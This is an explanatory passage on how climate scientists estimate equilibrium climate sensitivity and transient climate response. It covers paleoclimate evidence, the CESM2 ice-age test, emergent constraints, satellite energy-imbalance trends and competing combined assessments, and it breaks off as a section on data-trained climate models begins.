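In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026), Cooper, Armour and colleagues then repeated the ice-age analysis for the Pliocene and found the same kind of bias. With less ice in Antarctica and Greenland, the Southern Ocean and North Atlantic warmed especially strongly, low clouds thinned, and the planet absorbed more sunlight. With a total forcing of 3.9 W/m² and 4.1 K of warming, λ was about 0.95, which gives a sensitivity of 4.2 K. Adding a correction of 0.37 to λ lowers the sensitivity to 3.0 K. In the paper's full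 calculation, the best-fitting sensitivity falls from 3.7 to 2.7 K.

So a reconstruction that seemed to imply high sensitivity implies moderate sensitivity when researchers use its map as well as its global average. Combined with evidence from the ice age and other sources, it gives a best estimate of 2.8 °C. The size of the correction is still quite uncertain (± 0.32), largely because there are few cores from the Southern Ocean, where the pattern matters most. The correction also assumes that the ice sheets stay in place. If West Antarctica lost its ice, some of the feedbacks that amplified Pliocene warming could return.

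### A model that failed the ice age

CESM2 is a global model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Its ECS is about 5.6 °C, up from between 2 and 4 °C in earlier versions. There were reasons to take the increase seriously. CESM2 reproduced twentieth-century warming well, and it represented clouds in more detail, with more realistic amounts of liquid water in those over the Southern Ocean. By early 2021, eight CMIP6 models, including CESM2, had a reported ECS above 5 °C.

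*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reports that CESM2, when given the greenhouse gases and ice sheets of the Last Glacial Maximum, simulated more than 11 °C of global cooling, about twice what proxies indicate. The paper attributes the excess to changes in how much sunlight the model's clouds reflected, and concludes that the model's high ECS is incompatible with the ice-age evidence.

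In 2022 modellers looked for the fault by replacing the new cloud schemes with older ones, one at a time. They used a coarser grid to save computing time, so the standard model's numbers differ a little from those above. The cooling estimated from proxies is 4.4 to 6.8 °C.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years (°C) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Older turbulence scheme | 8.9 | 6.2 |
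| Older scheme for droplets and ice crystals | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Older scheme for how ice crystals form | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New schemes, cap on ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New schemes, cap removed and shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The turbulence scheme made almost no difference, so the problem lay in the treatment of droplets and ice. The modellers wanted to keep the newer schemes because they had better physics. They then found a leftover cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Nobody had updated the cap when developers introduced a new way of forming crystals.

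Removing the cap reduced the cooling but produced about ten times too many crystals in some regions. Calculating the cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600 largely fixed that and further weakened the cloud feedback. After minor tuning, the revised model had an ECS of 3.9 °C. Its simulated ice age was 6.7 °C colder than pre-industrial times after 500 years and still cooling slightly, so it may remain a little too cold.

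The original and revised versions of the model both reproduce twentieth-century warming, even though their sensitivities differ by more than 1.5 °C. The effect of aerosols on clouds is 20% weaker in the revised version, which is the trade-off between aerosols and sensitivity described earlier. The ice age could distinguish between the two versions because its forcing was much larger and did not depend on modern pollution.

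The modellers chose the changes partly because they improved the simulation of the ice age, so the better match is not an independent test of the revised model. They also had other reasons, since the cap was out of date and a simulation should not depend heavily on the length of its time steps. But the revised model reproduces some features of modern clouds better than the original and others slightly worse. The proxy range of 4.4 to 6.8 °C comes from data assimilation that started from simulations by CESM2's predecessor. This could have shifted the range somewhat, but probably not enough to make a cooling of 11 °C realistic.

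### Speed and starting point

An obvious objection is that no known past climate warmed as fast as today's from a similar starting state. The best-known rapid warming is the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, when a huge release of carbon warmed the planet by roughly 5 °C. Sherwood and colleagues cite evidence that this took less than 20,000 years and perhaps as little as 4,000. Even over 4,000 years, the warming would have averaged about 0.01 °C per decade, around a twentieth of the present rate. The planet was already much warmer than now, with CO2 at perhaps 900 parts per million, and the continents were arranged differently. Sherwood and colleagues left this period out of their final estimate because they had little basis for judging how its feedbacks differed from modern ones.

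The objection about speed is weaker for ECS, because the ice-age and Pliocene estimates use climates that had roughly settled. But past climates are little help in estimating TCR or in judging whether rapid melting could disrupt an ocean current within decades. The difference in starting state affects ECS directly, and correcting for it relies on atmospheric models, which simulate clouds with uncertainty.

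The ice age makes extreme sensitivities hard to defend. If doubling CO2 warmed the planet by only 1 K, then even an ice age just 3 K colder, at the very edge of the evidence, would require a forcing of about −8 W/m² from the ice sheets, at least twice the usual estimates. Sherwood and colleagues estimate that with a sensitivity of 6 K, CO2 alone would have cooled the planet by about 4 K. Even with a total cooling of 7 K, that leaves only 3 K for the ice sheets and all the other forcings, which together could have contributed only about −2 W/m², less than half of what researchers estimate.

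Neither case is strictly impossible, since several errors could coincide. The test is much less decisive between the extremes. The models in two earlier rounds of ice-age simulations had sensitivities from about 2 to 5 K, and Sherwood and colleagues judged that the evidence could not strongly distinguish between them.

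## Using present measurements to narrow future warming

In CMIP6 models, the transient climate response (TCR) ranges from about 1.3 to 3 K. Past climates do little to narrow this range because most of them changed too slowly, so climate scientists turn to measurements of the present climate. They look for a measurable quantity that correlates with TCR across models. If the models that simulate the fastest warming since the 1970s also have the highest TCR, the measured warming gives scientists a reason to trust some models over others. Such a relation is called an *emergent constraint* because it emerges only from comparing many models.

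### From a line to an estimate

Researchers calculate a measurable quantity x and a future quantity y in every model, and fit a straight line through the results. They then enter the real, measured x and read off y. The error in y comes from the scatter of the models around the line and from the error in the measurement. For TCR, the usual line is:

TCR = s × ΔT + η

- ΔT is the warming between two periods, such as 1975–1985 and 2014–2024.
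- s is the slope. In theory it equals F₂ₓ/ΔF, the forcing from doubled CO2 divided by the increase in forcing between the two periods.
- η (eta) is an offset. In theory it is zero, because a planet with no sensitivity to forcing would not have warmed. Researchers include it to absorb systematic errors in the models and the fit.

*Emergent constraints on transient climate response (TCR) and equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS)* (Nijsse, Cox and Williamson, 2020) derives the relation from a simple model with a shallow and a deep layer of ocean. Over periods longer than a decade and shorter than a century, the shallow layer roughly keeps up with the forcing while the deep layer has barely warmed. The model then reduces to the earlier equation T = F/(λ + κ). Recent warming is ΔT = ΔF/(λ + κ), and TCR is F₂ₓ/(λ + κ). Dividing TCR by recent warming cancels λ and κ, which are hard to measure, and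 gives TCR = (F₂ₓ/ΔF) × ΔT.

Hausfather and colleagues used the same formula to score old projections, but they had to enter an estimate of the forcing. An emergent constraint takes its slope from the models, so the method assumes that forcing rose about as much in reality as in the models.

That assumption is safest after about 1975. Earlier in the twentieth century, aerosol pollution grew along with CO2, and stronger aerosol cooling could offset higher sensitivity, which hid the differences between models. Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues found in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (2020) that aerosols changed the temperature by only about −0.01 °C per decade between 1981 and 2014 in the average CMIP6 model, while the observed warming was close to 0.19 °C per decade.

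Five invented models are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Model | ΔT (K) | TCR (K) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| E | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The best-fitting line is TCR = 1.75 × ΔT + 0.25. If the measured warming is 0.9 K, the estimated TCR is about 1.8 K.

Each model misses the line by 0.10 or 0.15 K. With so few models, the standard formula for prediction error gives 0.175 K. If the measured warming is uncertain by 0.05 K, that contributes another 1.75 × 0.05, or 0.09 K. The combined error is √(0.175² + 0.09²), or 0.20 K, which gives a 90% range of about 1.5 to 2.15 K. The five models on their own ranged from 1.4 to 2.8 K.

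If forcing rose by 2 W/m² between the two periods, the slope should in theory be 4/2, or 2, with no offset. Real fits are often flatter, because internal variability adds noise to each model's ΔT, and noise in x flattens a fitted line. A positive η partly compensates for the flatter slope.

### Constraints that failed

Researchers can easily find a line like this by accident. Models produce many variables, and if a researcher checked 1,000 that had nothing to do with climate sensitivity, about 50 would still pass the usual 5% test of significance. A constraint therefore needs a physical explanation. In a 2018 review, Peter Caldwell and colleagues considered 19 published constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) and judged only four credible. They found the others either implausible or untestable with their method.

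A new generation of models provides a stricter test, since nobody could have used it to find the relation. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, applied 11 published constraints to CMIP6 models. Eight were statistically significant in CMIP5 models but only five in CMIP6 models, though five is still more than chance would produce. The ranges for ECS were on average 51% wider with CMIP6 than with CMIP5.

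One of the worst failures had an unusually good theory behind it. When nudged, a ball in a shallow bowl rolls further and returns more slowly than a ball in a steep one. By the same logic, a planet with a small λ should have larger and longer-lasting temperature fluctuations, and should warm more when CO2 doubles. In 2018 Peter Cox and colleagues estimated an ECS of 2.8 ± 0.6 K from the size of the year-to-year fluctuations and how closely each year resembled the one before.

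Their measure accounted for 31% of the variance in ECS in CMIP5 models but 1% in CMIP6 models, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other researchers found that the predicted straight-line relationship no longer holds once the simple model behind the theory includes a deep ocean. Another constraint, based on the humidity of tropical air at different heights, changed sign between the two generations of models.

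Schlund and colleagues suggest that the source of the differences in ECS between models has changed. In CMIP5, ECS varied mainly because of low clouds over subtropical oceans, and many of the constraints concerned those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean matter more, so good measurements of subtropical clouds narrow ECS less than before. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating such a constraint as evidence about the process it measures, not about ECS as a whole.

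The TCR constraint has held up better. Nijsse and colleagues estimated a TCR of 1.68 K from CMIP6 models and got a result within 0.1 K of that from CMIP5 models, although many more of the CMIP6 models have a high TCR. Tokarska and colleagues subtracted the global average from each model's map of recent warming and found that the remaining regional pattern, mostly extra warming in the Arctic and over land, also correlated with TCR. A coincidence in the global averages would be unlikely to produce this regional correlation too.

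A test on new models cannot reveal an error that every generation of models shares. The mismatch in the tropical Pacific may involve such an error, in which case the measured warming gives a TCR that is too low. Armour and colleagues argue that if the mismatch is a fault in the models and not a natural fluctuation, it largely invalidates constraints based on past warming. Lutsko (2020), in *Be Careful Using Historical Warming to Infer Climate Sensitivity*, had already pointed out that constraints based on warming favoured low sensitivities while those based on low clouds favoured high ones.

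### Letting one model play the Earth

Researchers can't check an estimate of the Earth's TCR against the true value, but they know every model's TCR. In a *perfect-model test*, they treat one model as the real world. They fit the line to the other models, use the chosen model's past warming as the measurement, and compare the predicted TCR with that model's true TCR.

If we leave model E out of the invented models above, the line becomes TCR = 1.5 × ΔT + 0.45. Model E warmed by 1.4 K, so its predicted TCR is 2.55 K, which is 0.25 K below its true TCR of 2.8 K. Repeating this for every model shows whether typical misses are as large as the stated error. Researchers can also make a prediction from each of many runs of the same model. Those runs differ only in their natural fluctuations, so the spread of the predictions shows how far chance alone could move the estimate.

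*Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased low in historical simulations* tests a different method, which calculates TCR from the past energy budget. When applied to historical simulations from eight CMIP6 models, the method gave values about 12% below the models' true TCR, because feedbacks and the ocean's uptake of heat changed over time. An emergent constraint would correct for such an average bias, since researchers fit the line to the models' true TCRs. But the correction is right only if estimates for the real climate have the same bias.

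Perfect-model tests have the same limit. Smith compares them to painting one of the golf balls red, but it still bounces like a golf ball. A method that fails the test is probably unreliable, but the test cannot detect errors common to all models.

### Temperature trends up to 2024

The years 2023 and 2024 were the warmest on record at the time, and many people wondered whether the climate was more sensitive than scientists had thought. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 31 CMIP6 models and temperatures up to 2024. They compared average temperatures for 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, because averaging smooths out most of the effect of El Niño. They estimated TCR at 1.81 K, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 K.

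Adding the years 2020–2024, which included record-breaking years, raised the central estimate by less than 0.05 K. The models also warm during those years, so the estimate rises only if the real world warmed faster than expected from the models. The result is about 0.1 K higher than the 2020 results, mainly because the keepers of one of the main temperature records had since revised its recent warming upwards.

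Boardman and colleagues conclude that the heat of 2023 and 2024 does not justify raising the likely range, and that limiting warming to 2 °C is still feasible. They acknowledge that the pattern effect could weaken the link between past and future warming, but they do not correct for it. They did check whether they had underestimated slow natural fluctuations. Under the most extreme assumption, taken from the model with the largest discrepancy, the range widens only to 1.18–2.42 K.

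### Splitting the energy imbalance in two

A different measurement points to higher sensitivity. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) compared 37 CMIP6 models with satellite data for 2001–2023. A model's ECS was clearly related to its separate trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat, but not to its trend in the Earth's energy imbalance.

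A sensitive model warms quickly, so it emits much more heat. It also loses snow, ice and often cloud, so it absorbs much more sunlight. The two changes largely cancel in the total. Both changes are weak in a model with low sensitivity, which can end up with the same total, so the total is little help in estimating sensitivity.

Both changes are strong in the satellite data. The trends were far too weak in every model with an ECS below 2.5 K, and Myhre and colleagues calculate that all models with an ECS of 2.93 K or less fall outside the satellite range. This is hard to reconcile with the best estimate of 2.8 °C that Cooper and colleagues reached by combining past climates with other evidence.

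The pattern effect does not seem to explain the result. When researchers imposed the observed ocean temperatures on the atmospheric part of a low-sensitivity model, its trends remained well below the measured ones. Cleaner air could explain it in principle, but a model with an ECS of 2.5 K could match the satellites only if models underestimate the recent aerosol forcing trend by at least half.

This evidence excludes low sensitivities much better than it distinguishes among high ones. Among models with an ECS of 4 K or more, trends varied widely and did not correlate with sensitivity.

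### Where the higher estimate comes from

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, used the split between sunlight and heat to constrain the transient climate response (TCR), and combined this constraint with temperature. They also tried to remove internal variability from the measurements.

To do this, they started with simulations. They averaged many runs of the same climate model, then subtracted that average from a single run to isolate the natural part of each year's temperature. They trained a statistical model to estimate that part from a map of surface temperatures, applied it to the observed maps, and subtracted its estimates from the observed temperatures. They did the same for absorbed sunlight and emitted heat.

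The correction was largest for 1981–2014, the period Tokarska and colleagues used for their main estimate of TCR. That period includes the years after 1998 when warming seemed to pause. Natural fluctuations had lowered the trend by 0.026 K per decade, or less than 0.1 K over the whole period. Because the slope of the line is more than 2, this lowered the estimate of TCR by 0.21 K. Gyuleva called the choice of period "really bad luck" in an interview for *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026).

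The published central estimates show how much each choice matters:

| Study | Measurement | Period | Variability filter | TCR (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokarska and colleagues | Temperature | 1981–2014 | No | 1.60 |
| Tokarska and colleagues | Temperature | 1981–2017 | No | 1.71 |
| Nijsse and colleagues | Temperature | 1975–2019 | No | 1.68 |
| Boardman and colleagues | Temperature | 1975–2024 | No | 1.81 |
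| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature | 1981–2024 | No | 1.7 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature | 1981–2024 | Yes | 1.8 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature | 2001–2024 | Yes | 2.0 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Sunlight and heat | 2001–2024 | Yes | 2.4 |

The two 2026 teams hardly disagree about the long temperature record. Filtering raises the estimate by 0.1 K, to almost exactly what Boardman and colleagues found without a filter. Starting in 2001 adds another 0.2 K, and switching from temperature to the satellite measurements adds 0.4 K.

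The final range of 1.9 to 2.6 K is the overlap of the estimates. Its lower end comes from the satellite constraint and its upper end from the temperature trend since 2001. With the longer temperature record, the upper end would be 2.3 K. Gyuleva and colleagues describe the range as an "informed guess", and it is less formal than Boardman's. The overlap of two 90% ranges does not have a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the estimates conflict because the models share an error, the true value could lie outside the overlap.

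The measured trends in temperature and energy imbalance conflict to some extent. No model matched both when the temperature data started in 1981 and the satellite data in 2001, even after filtering. One family of models matched both when the two datasets started in 2001. Gyuleva and colleagues think that the models may link temperature and energy imbalance wrongly, that the real climate may have responded more strongly since 2001, or both.

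The case for such a shift is weak so far. In their own perfect-model test, natural fluctuations could move the estimate as much as changing the period did. They also warn, in their conference summary of the work, that constraints from shorter, more recent trends are much more uncertain. Chance affects the satellite constraint less, because models differ in their split between sunlight and heat by far more than natural fluctuations can explain.

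Tuning may explain those large differences. Modellers tune to global temperature and the total imbalance, directly or indirectly, so models tend to agree on both. As far as Gyuleva and colleagues know, nobody systematically tunes to the separate trends in sunlight and heat, so researchers can still use those trends to tell good models from bad ones.

### How other scientists responded

The climate scientist Drew Shindell told Aris that filtering out natural variability was a valuable step, but that he was not yet convinced the radiation trends are a good test of models. One reason for doubt is that the cause of the extra absorbed sunlight is unsettled. If cleaner air caused more of it than the models allow, the satellite constraint would count a forcing as a feedback and overestimate TCR. The calculation by Myhre and colleagues makes it unlikely that this error is large enough to support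 an ECS of 2.5 K, but a smaller error could still bring the TCR estimate down from 2.4 K.

Satellites have measured a larger increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than occurs in any of the CMIP6 models that Myhre and colleagues examined. An emergent constraint is most reliable when the real climate falls within the range of the models. Here it falls outside that range in at least one respect, so all the models may be missing something.

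Bjorn Stevens, a leading cloud researcher, has questioned the total trend, telling colleagues at a workshop that "something must be wrong there," according to *Die Beschleunigung* (von Brackel, 2026). Ocean heat measurements from the Argo network of floats show a very similar change in the imbalance, which makes a large satellite error less likely. But they cannot confirm the split between sunlight and heat, for which there is only one satellite dataset.

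Gyuleva told Aris that the results need confirmation from other sources, but the article is less cautious and raises one projection of warming in 2100 from 2.6 to 3.25 °C. It adds 25% because the middle of the new range, 2.25 K, is 25% above the IPCC's 1.8 K. But almost 1.4 °C of the projected 2.6 °C has already happened, and a new estimate of TCR cannot change that. Adding 25% only to the remaining warming would give about 2.9 °C. This is also crude, since a higher TCR could mean that natural fluctuations or aerosols have offset some of the warming so far.

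Douville and Allan used temperature and the energy imbalance together to constrain projections directly. They found that even in a low-emission scenario, the Earth's heating rate is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, more than ten years later than in the unadjusted projections.

More data will help with only part of the disagreement. A longer temperature record should show whether the faster warming since 2001 was partly chance. The next update may matter, since 2026 will probably tie with 2024 as the warmest year, according to Carbon Brief's *Climate system* page. Most of the uncertainty in the satellite constraint comes from the models' scatter around the line, which more years of measurements would do little to reduce. Steven Sherwood, who led the 2020 sensitivity assessment, called the new conclusion plausible but told Aris that improving on it would require better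 climate models.

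## Combining independent lines of evidence into one range

Satellite trends suggest that the climate is fairly sensitive, while evidence from the ice age suggests that it is moderately sensitive. Both estimates depend on assumptions that could be wrong. Climate scientists can get a more reliable estimate by asking which values of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) fit all the evidence. The most influential attempt is the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and 24 colleagues, who tried to narrow a range that had barely changed in forty years.

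### The range from 1979

In 1979 a committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that ECS was probably between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The committee had little evidence, and the first two global climate models gave about 2 and 4 °C, according to Skeptical Science. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, credit the committee with not taking those models at face value. It considered how processes missing from the models might change the answer, kept the models' average as its best guess and set a wide range around it, without giving the range a probability.

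The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, now with a probability of at least 66%. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, quoted by Skeptical Science, thinks the Charney committee's stated uncertainty was far too small for what it knew. If he is right, gathering enough evidence to justify the range took decades, and the unchanged range doesn't imply a lack of progress. The different kinds of evidence also disagreed, since historical warming usually gave lower estimates than models and past climates did. Because the IPCC reviews research but does not conduct it, it was limited in how far it could combine these kinds of evidence statistically.

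### Multiplying likelihoods

Sherwood and colleagues used three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates (mainly the last ice age and the Pliocene). For each line they worked out a *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if ECS had a given value. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(ECS | evidence) ∝ P(ECS) × L(feedbacks) × L(history) × L(past climates)

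The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(ECS) is the *prior*, the probability of each value before considering the evidence. The real calculation covers a continuous range of values and also treats the forcings and past temperatures as uncertain, but five values and some invented likelihoods show how it works. All five values start equally probable.

| ECS (K) | Feedbacks | History | Past climates | Product | Probability |
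|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.378 | 21.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 56.9% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 17.9% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.064 | 3.6% |

The feedback evidence alone gives an ECS of 5 K a probability of 14%. The historical record alone gives it 23%, and the evidence from past climates alone gives it 7%. Together they give it less than 4%, because all three lines of evidence would have to be wrong in the same direction.

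Multiplying the columns only works if the lines of evidence have independent errors. If all three columns repeated the feedback evidence, multiplying them would still give 5 K a probability of about 4%. The correct probability would be 14%, because the second and third columns would add no information.

Sherwood and colleagues use thermometers to make the same point. If a thermometer has a typical error of 2 °C, adding a reading from an equally accurate infrared sensor cuts the error to 1.4 °C. A second reading from the same thermometer doesn't help. If the second reading comes from another thermometer by the same manufacturer, whether it helps depends on why such thermometers go wrong.

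### Looking for shared errors

Climate models are the most obvious possible source of dependence among the three lines of evidence, because Sherwood and colleagues used them to help interpret all three. Modellers also know the temperature record and may have discarded models or feedbacks that seemed to conflict with it. The feedback evidence could then partly repeat the historical evidence. To limit this overlap, the team did not use the climate sensitivities that the models produce, and looked for support for each important feedback in observations or in detailed simulations of small areas.

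Some shared errors would do little harm because they cancel. If scientists have overestimated how strongly airborne particles cool the planet, they will overestimate sensitivity when they infer it from recent warming but underestimate it when they use the ice age, because the air was dusty then.

The tropical Pacific is more worrying because, if the strengthening temperature contrast there is a lasting response to CO2 that models miss, the estimates from feedbacks and from history are both too high. Sherwood and colleagues tested this by assuming that the two lines of evidence share an error. The 90% range from those two lines alone widened only from 2.2–6.9 K to 2.1–7.4 K, because most of the error in each line was still independent of the other. That is reassuring only if the shared error they chose was large enough, and the mismatch between models and observations in the Pacific is now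 hard to attribute to chance.

Nobody can list the errors that nobody has thought of. As a cruder check, the team repeated the calculation with large parts of the evidence removed:

| Calculation | Median (K) | 66% range (K) | 90% range (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without feedbacks | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without history | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
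| Without past cold climates | 3.2 | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without past warm climates | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| All three lines, different prior | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

They concluded from these tests that the 66% range would stay within 2.3–4.5 K under plausible changes in assumptions. They considered discarding all the feedback evidence too extreme to be plausible, since it would mean rejecting much of what is known about climate physics.

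Changing the prior raises the upper end more than any of the removals in the table, though dropping the cold and warm past climates together raises it further, to 6.4 K for the 90% range. The main calculation treats equal steps in the feedback parameter λ as equally probable before the evidence is considered. With a forcing of 4 W/m² from doubled CO2, a λ between 1 and 2 means an ECS of 2–4 K, and a λ between 0.5 and 1 means 4–8 K. The 4–8 K range therefore starts with half the probability of the 2–4 K range. If equal steps in ECS are equally probable instead, it starts with twice the probability. Sherwood and colleagues preferred the first option because the second assumes, before any evidence, that feedbacks offset one another, but the data are not strong enough to make the choice irrelevant.

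### What extreme values would require

The historical record is the strongest evidence against a low ECS. An ECS of 1.5 K or less would require aerosols to have barely cooled the planet, or future warming to follow a very different pattern from the one scientists expect. It would also require an unexpected cloud feedback that resists warming, and past climate changes that were smaller than proxies indicate or had stronger causes than estimated. Sherwood and colleagues considered the probability negligible because all of these conditions would have to hold together.

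The historical record constrains high values much less. Aerosols or the pattern of ocean warming could have hidden much of the climate's sensitivity, and the IPCC concluded in 2021 that the historical energy budget gives no upper limit. The best evidence against high values is that the ice age was not as cold as a very sensitive climate would have made it. An ECS above 4.5 K would require ice sheets and dust to have had a much weaker effect than estimated, or feedbacks to be much weaker in cold climates. Clouds would also have to amplify warming more than observations suggest. The main calculation still gives such values a 7% chance, and the alternative calculations give them up to 18%.

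Compared with the Charney range, the low end rose by 1.1 K and the high end fell by 0.6 K. When Sherwood and colleagues allowed for different assumptions, the high end returned to 4.5 K. The main gain was therefore in ruling out a low climate sensitivity, which would have left more time to cut emissions.

### How the IPCC handled the hot models

The IPCC's 2021 report took a similar approach and gave a best estimate of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5–4 °C and a very likely range of 2–5 °C (IPCC). But the climate models disagreed more than before. The lowest sensitivity among the CMIP5 models was 2.1 K and the highest 4.7 K, while the CMIP6 models had a low of 1.8 K and a high of 5.6 K. About a fifth of the CMIP6 models warmed by 5 °C or more for doubled CO2, Zeke Hausfather told Climate Foresight (*The “hot model” problem*).

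Earlier IPCC reports mostly averaged the models with equal weight, a practice scientists call "model democracy". The IPCC gave it up in 2021, according to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?*. The 2021 report showed the sensitivities of CMIP6 models only for comparison, not as a line of evidence. For global temperature, the IPCC published "assessed" projections that combined model results with observational constraints. These were close to the CMIP5 projections, as Skeptical Science notes.

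Without an independent estimate of ECS, the IPCC could still have said that some models disagreed with the rest, but it would have had much weaker grounds for saying which were wrong.

The solution works for global temperature but not for someone studying floods in one river basin. That person needs daily rainfall, which only the full models provide, and may include the hot ones in an average without realising it (Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*). In a *Nature* comment, *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather and others urged researchers to follow the IPCC's example, suggesting among other things that they keep only models with a plausible transient climate response (TCR). Another approach, which the IPCC also used, is to report each model's results at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when the model reaches it. A hot model can still be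 useful for that if its rainfall at 2 °C doesn't depend much on how fast it warmed.

### A lower estimate from the same method

In 2022 the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis reran the assessment with a different prior and different inputs. His median was 2.16 K, with a 66% range of 1.75–2.7 K and a 90% range of 1.55–3.2 K. The two 66% ranges barely overlap, although both come from the same basic equations.

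Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion”*, sets out how each group of changes moved the median:

| Change, added to those above it | Median (K) |
|---|---|
| New prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.23 |
| Forcing from doubled CO2, and the ratio of long-run to effective sensitivity | 2.82 |
| Updated historical temperatures and non-aerosol forcings | 2.64 |
| Ice-age cooling and forcing | 2.51 |
| Pliocene inputs | 2.36 |
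| Cloud and Planck feedbacks | 2.19 |
| Historical aerosols and pattern effect | 2.16 |

The statistical corrections slightly raised the estimate, so its overall decrease came entirely from changes to the inputs. One correction fixed an error in Sherwood and colleagues' likelihood calculation that had made high sensitivities look less compatible with the historical record than they were.

The largest single step concerns a mismatch between the forcing and the feedback parameter λ. The assessment's measure of sensitivity comes from fitting a straight line to the first 150 years of a simulation after a large rise in CO2. Feedbacks change during those years, so the line starts at a lower forcing than the true one. Lewis argues that anyone who takes λ from the slope of that line must also take the forcing from its start. By this argument, the IPCC's forcing of 3.93 W/m² is 16% too high for this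 purpose and should be about 3.4 W/m². With a λ of 1.3, the IPCC's forcing gives a sensitivity of 3.0 K, and the lower forcing gives 2.6 K.

Sherwood and Forest replied that the supposed errors were mostly differences of opinion that barely affected the result. They attributed the low result to selective use of evidence, especially Lewis's rejection of a large pattern effect and a smaller estimate of aerosol cooling. Lewis's case is stronger on this point, because those two changes lower the median by only 0.03 K, and dropping the historical evidence altogether would leave the median unchanged. Lewis also did not use the historical evidence to exclude high values, since the 90% range from that evidence alone reached 7.6 K.

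Their more general objection holds up better. Sherwood and Forest argue that researchers should average over defensible approaches, because choosing one makes the range too narrow. Every group of choices Lewis made about inputs lowered the estimate. The original inputs may have been biased toward a high sensitivity, and Cooper and colleagues have since supported a lower estimate from the ice age, but Lewis's choices may also have been biased toward a low one. A 90% range that stops at 3.2 K makes little allowance for a bias in Lewis's choices. It also fits badly with the satellite trends that Myhre and colleagues found too strong for models with an ECS below about 2.9 K.

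The two sides also disagree about what a probability is. Lewis wants a mathematically computed prior, so that over many uses a 90% range contains the true value about 90% of the time. Sherwood and Forest want the range to express what an expert would bet serious money on, including doubts that no formula captures. Earth has only one ECS, so neither side can check its ranges against a long list of outcomes. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) is one attempt to make such assessments depend less on who carries them out.

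The argument reached US policy in July 2025, when the Department of Energy published a review by five researchers known for criticising mainstream climate science. They cited Lewis's figure to support a lower sensitivity than the IPCC's. More than 85 scientists responded with a joint critique that accused the review as a whole of citing the literature selectively and cherry-picking data.

### The case for 4.5 K

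James Hansen, whose 1988 projections were among the first from a global model, thinks the IPCC's estimate is too low. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued for an ECS of about 4.5 K. They attribute much of the recent loss of reflected sunlight to a strong cloud feedback. They also think aerosols offset more warming in the past than the IPCC estimates, which would imply a higher sensitivity for the same observed warming.

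*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Hansen and Kharecha, 2025) puts the chance that ECS exceeds 3 °C at more than 99%. The main calculation by Sherwood and colleagues puts it only slightly above 50%. Hansen and Kharecha argue that the IPCC's figure is lower because it relied too heavily on global models. This criticism is only partly fair, because the IPCC set aside the models' own sensitivities, though it still used models to interpret the other evidence.

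The climate scientist Ken Caldeira warned in Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025) against reading too much into short-term changes, as people did when warming seemed to pause after 1998. Hansen answered that the recent jump in temperature was too large to be noise, and that the case also rests on evidence from past climates. But Boardman and colleagues found that the record years hardly changed their estimate of TCR. They also cite a 2024 study by Skeie and colleagues that combined a standard range for aerosol forcing with the pattern effect and estimated an ECS of about 2.2 K. Similar warming can therefore support an ECS of 2.2 or 4.5 K, depending largely on aerosols and clouds.

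Hansen's case therefore depends more on past climates, where the evidence has become less favourable to it since 2020. Correcting for ocean patterns lowers the estimates from both the ice age and the Pliocene. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) also points to a middling value, based on the balance between ice and liquid water. An ECS of 4.5 K is still possible, and people planning for bad outcomes should take it seriously, but 99% confidence that ECS is above 3 K is much stronger than the combined evidence supports.

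## Models learned from data and the climates they were not trained on

Every estimate of climate sensitivity so far depends at some point on physical equations. In the past few years, researchers have built weather and climate models that learn how the atmosphere behaves from records of its past states, with few physical equations or none. Researchers choose the training data, so they can test directly how well a model fitted to one climate simulates another.

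### Learning the next six hours

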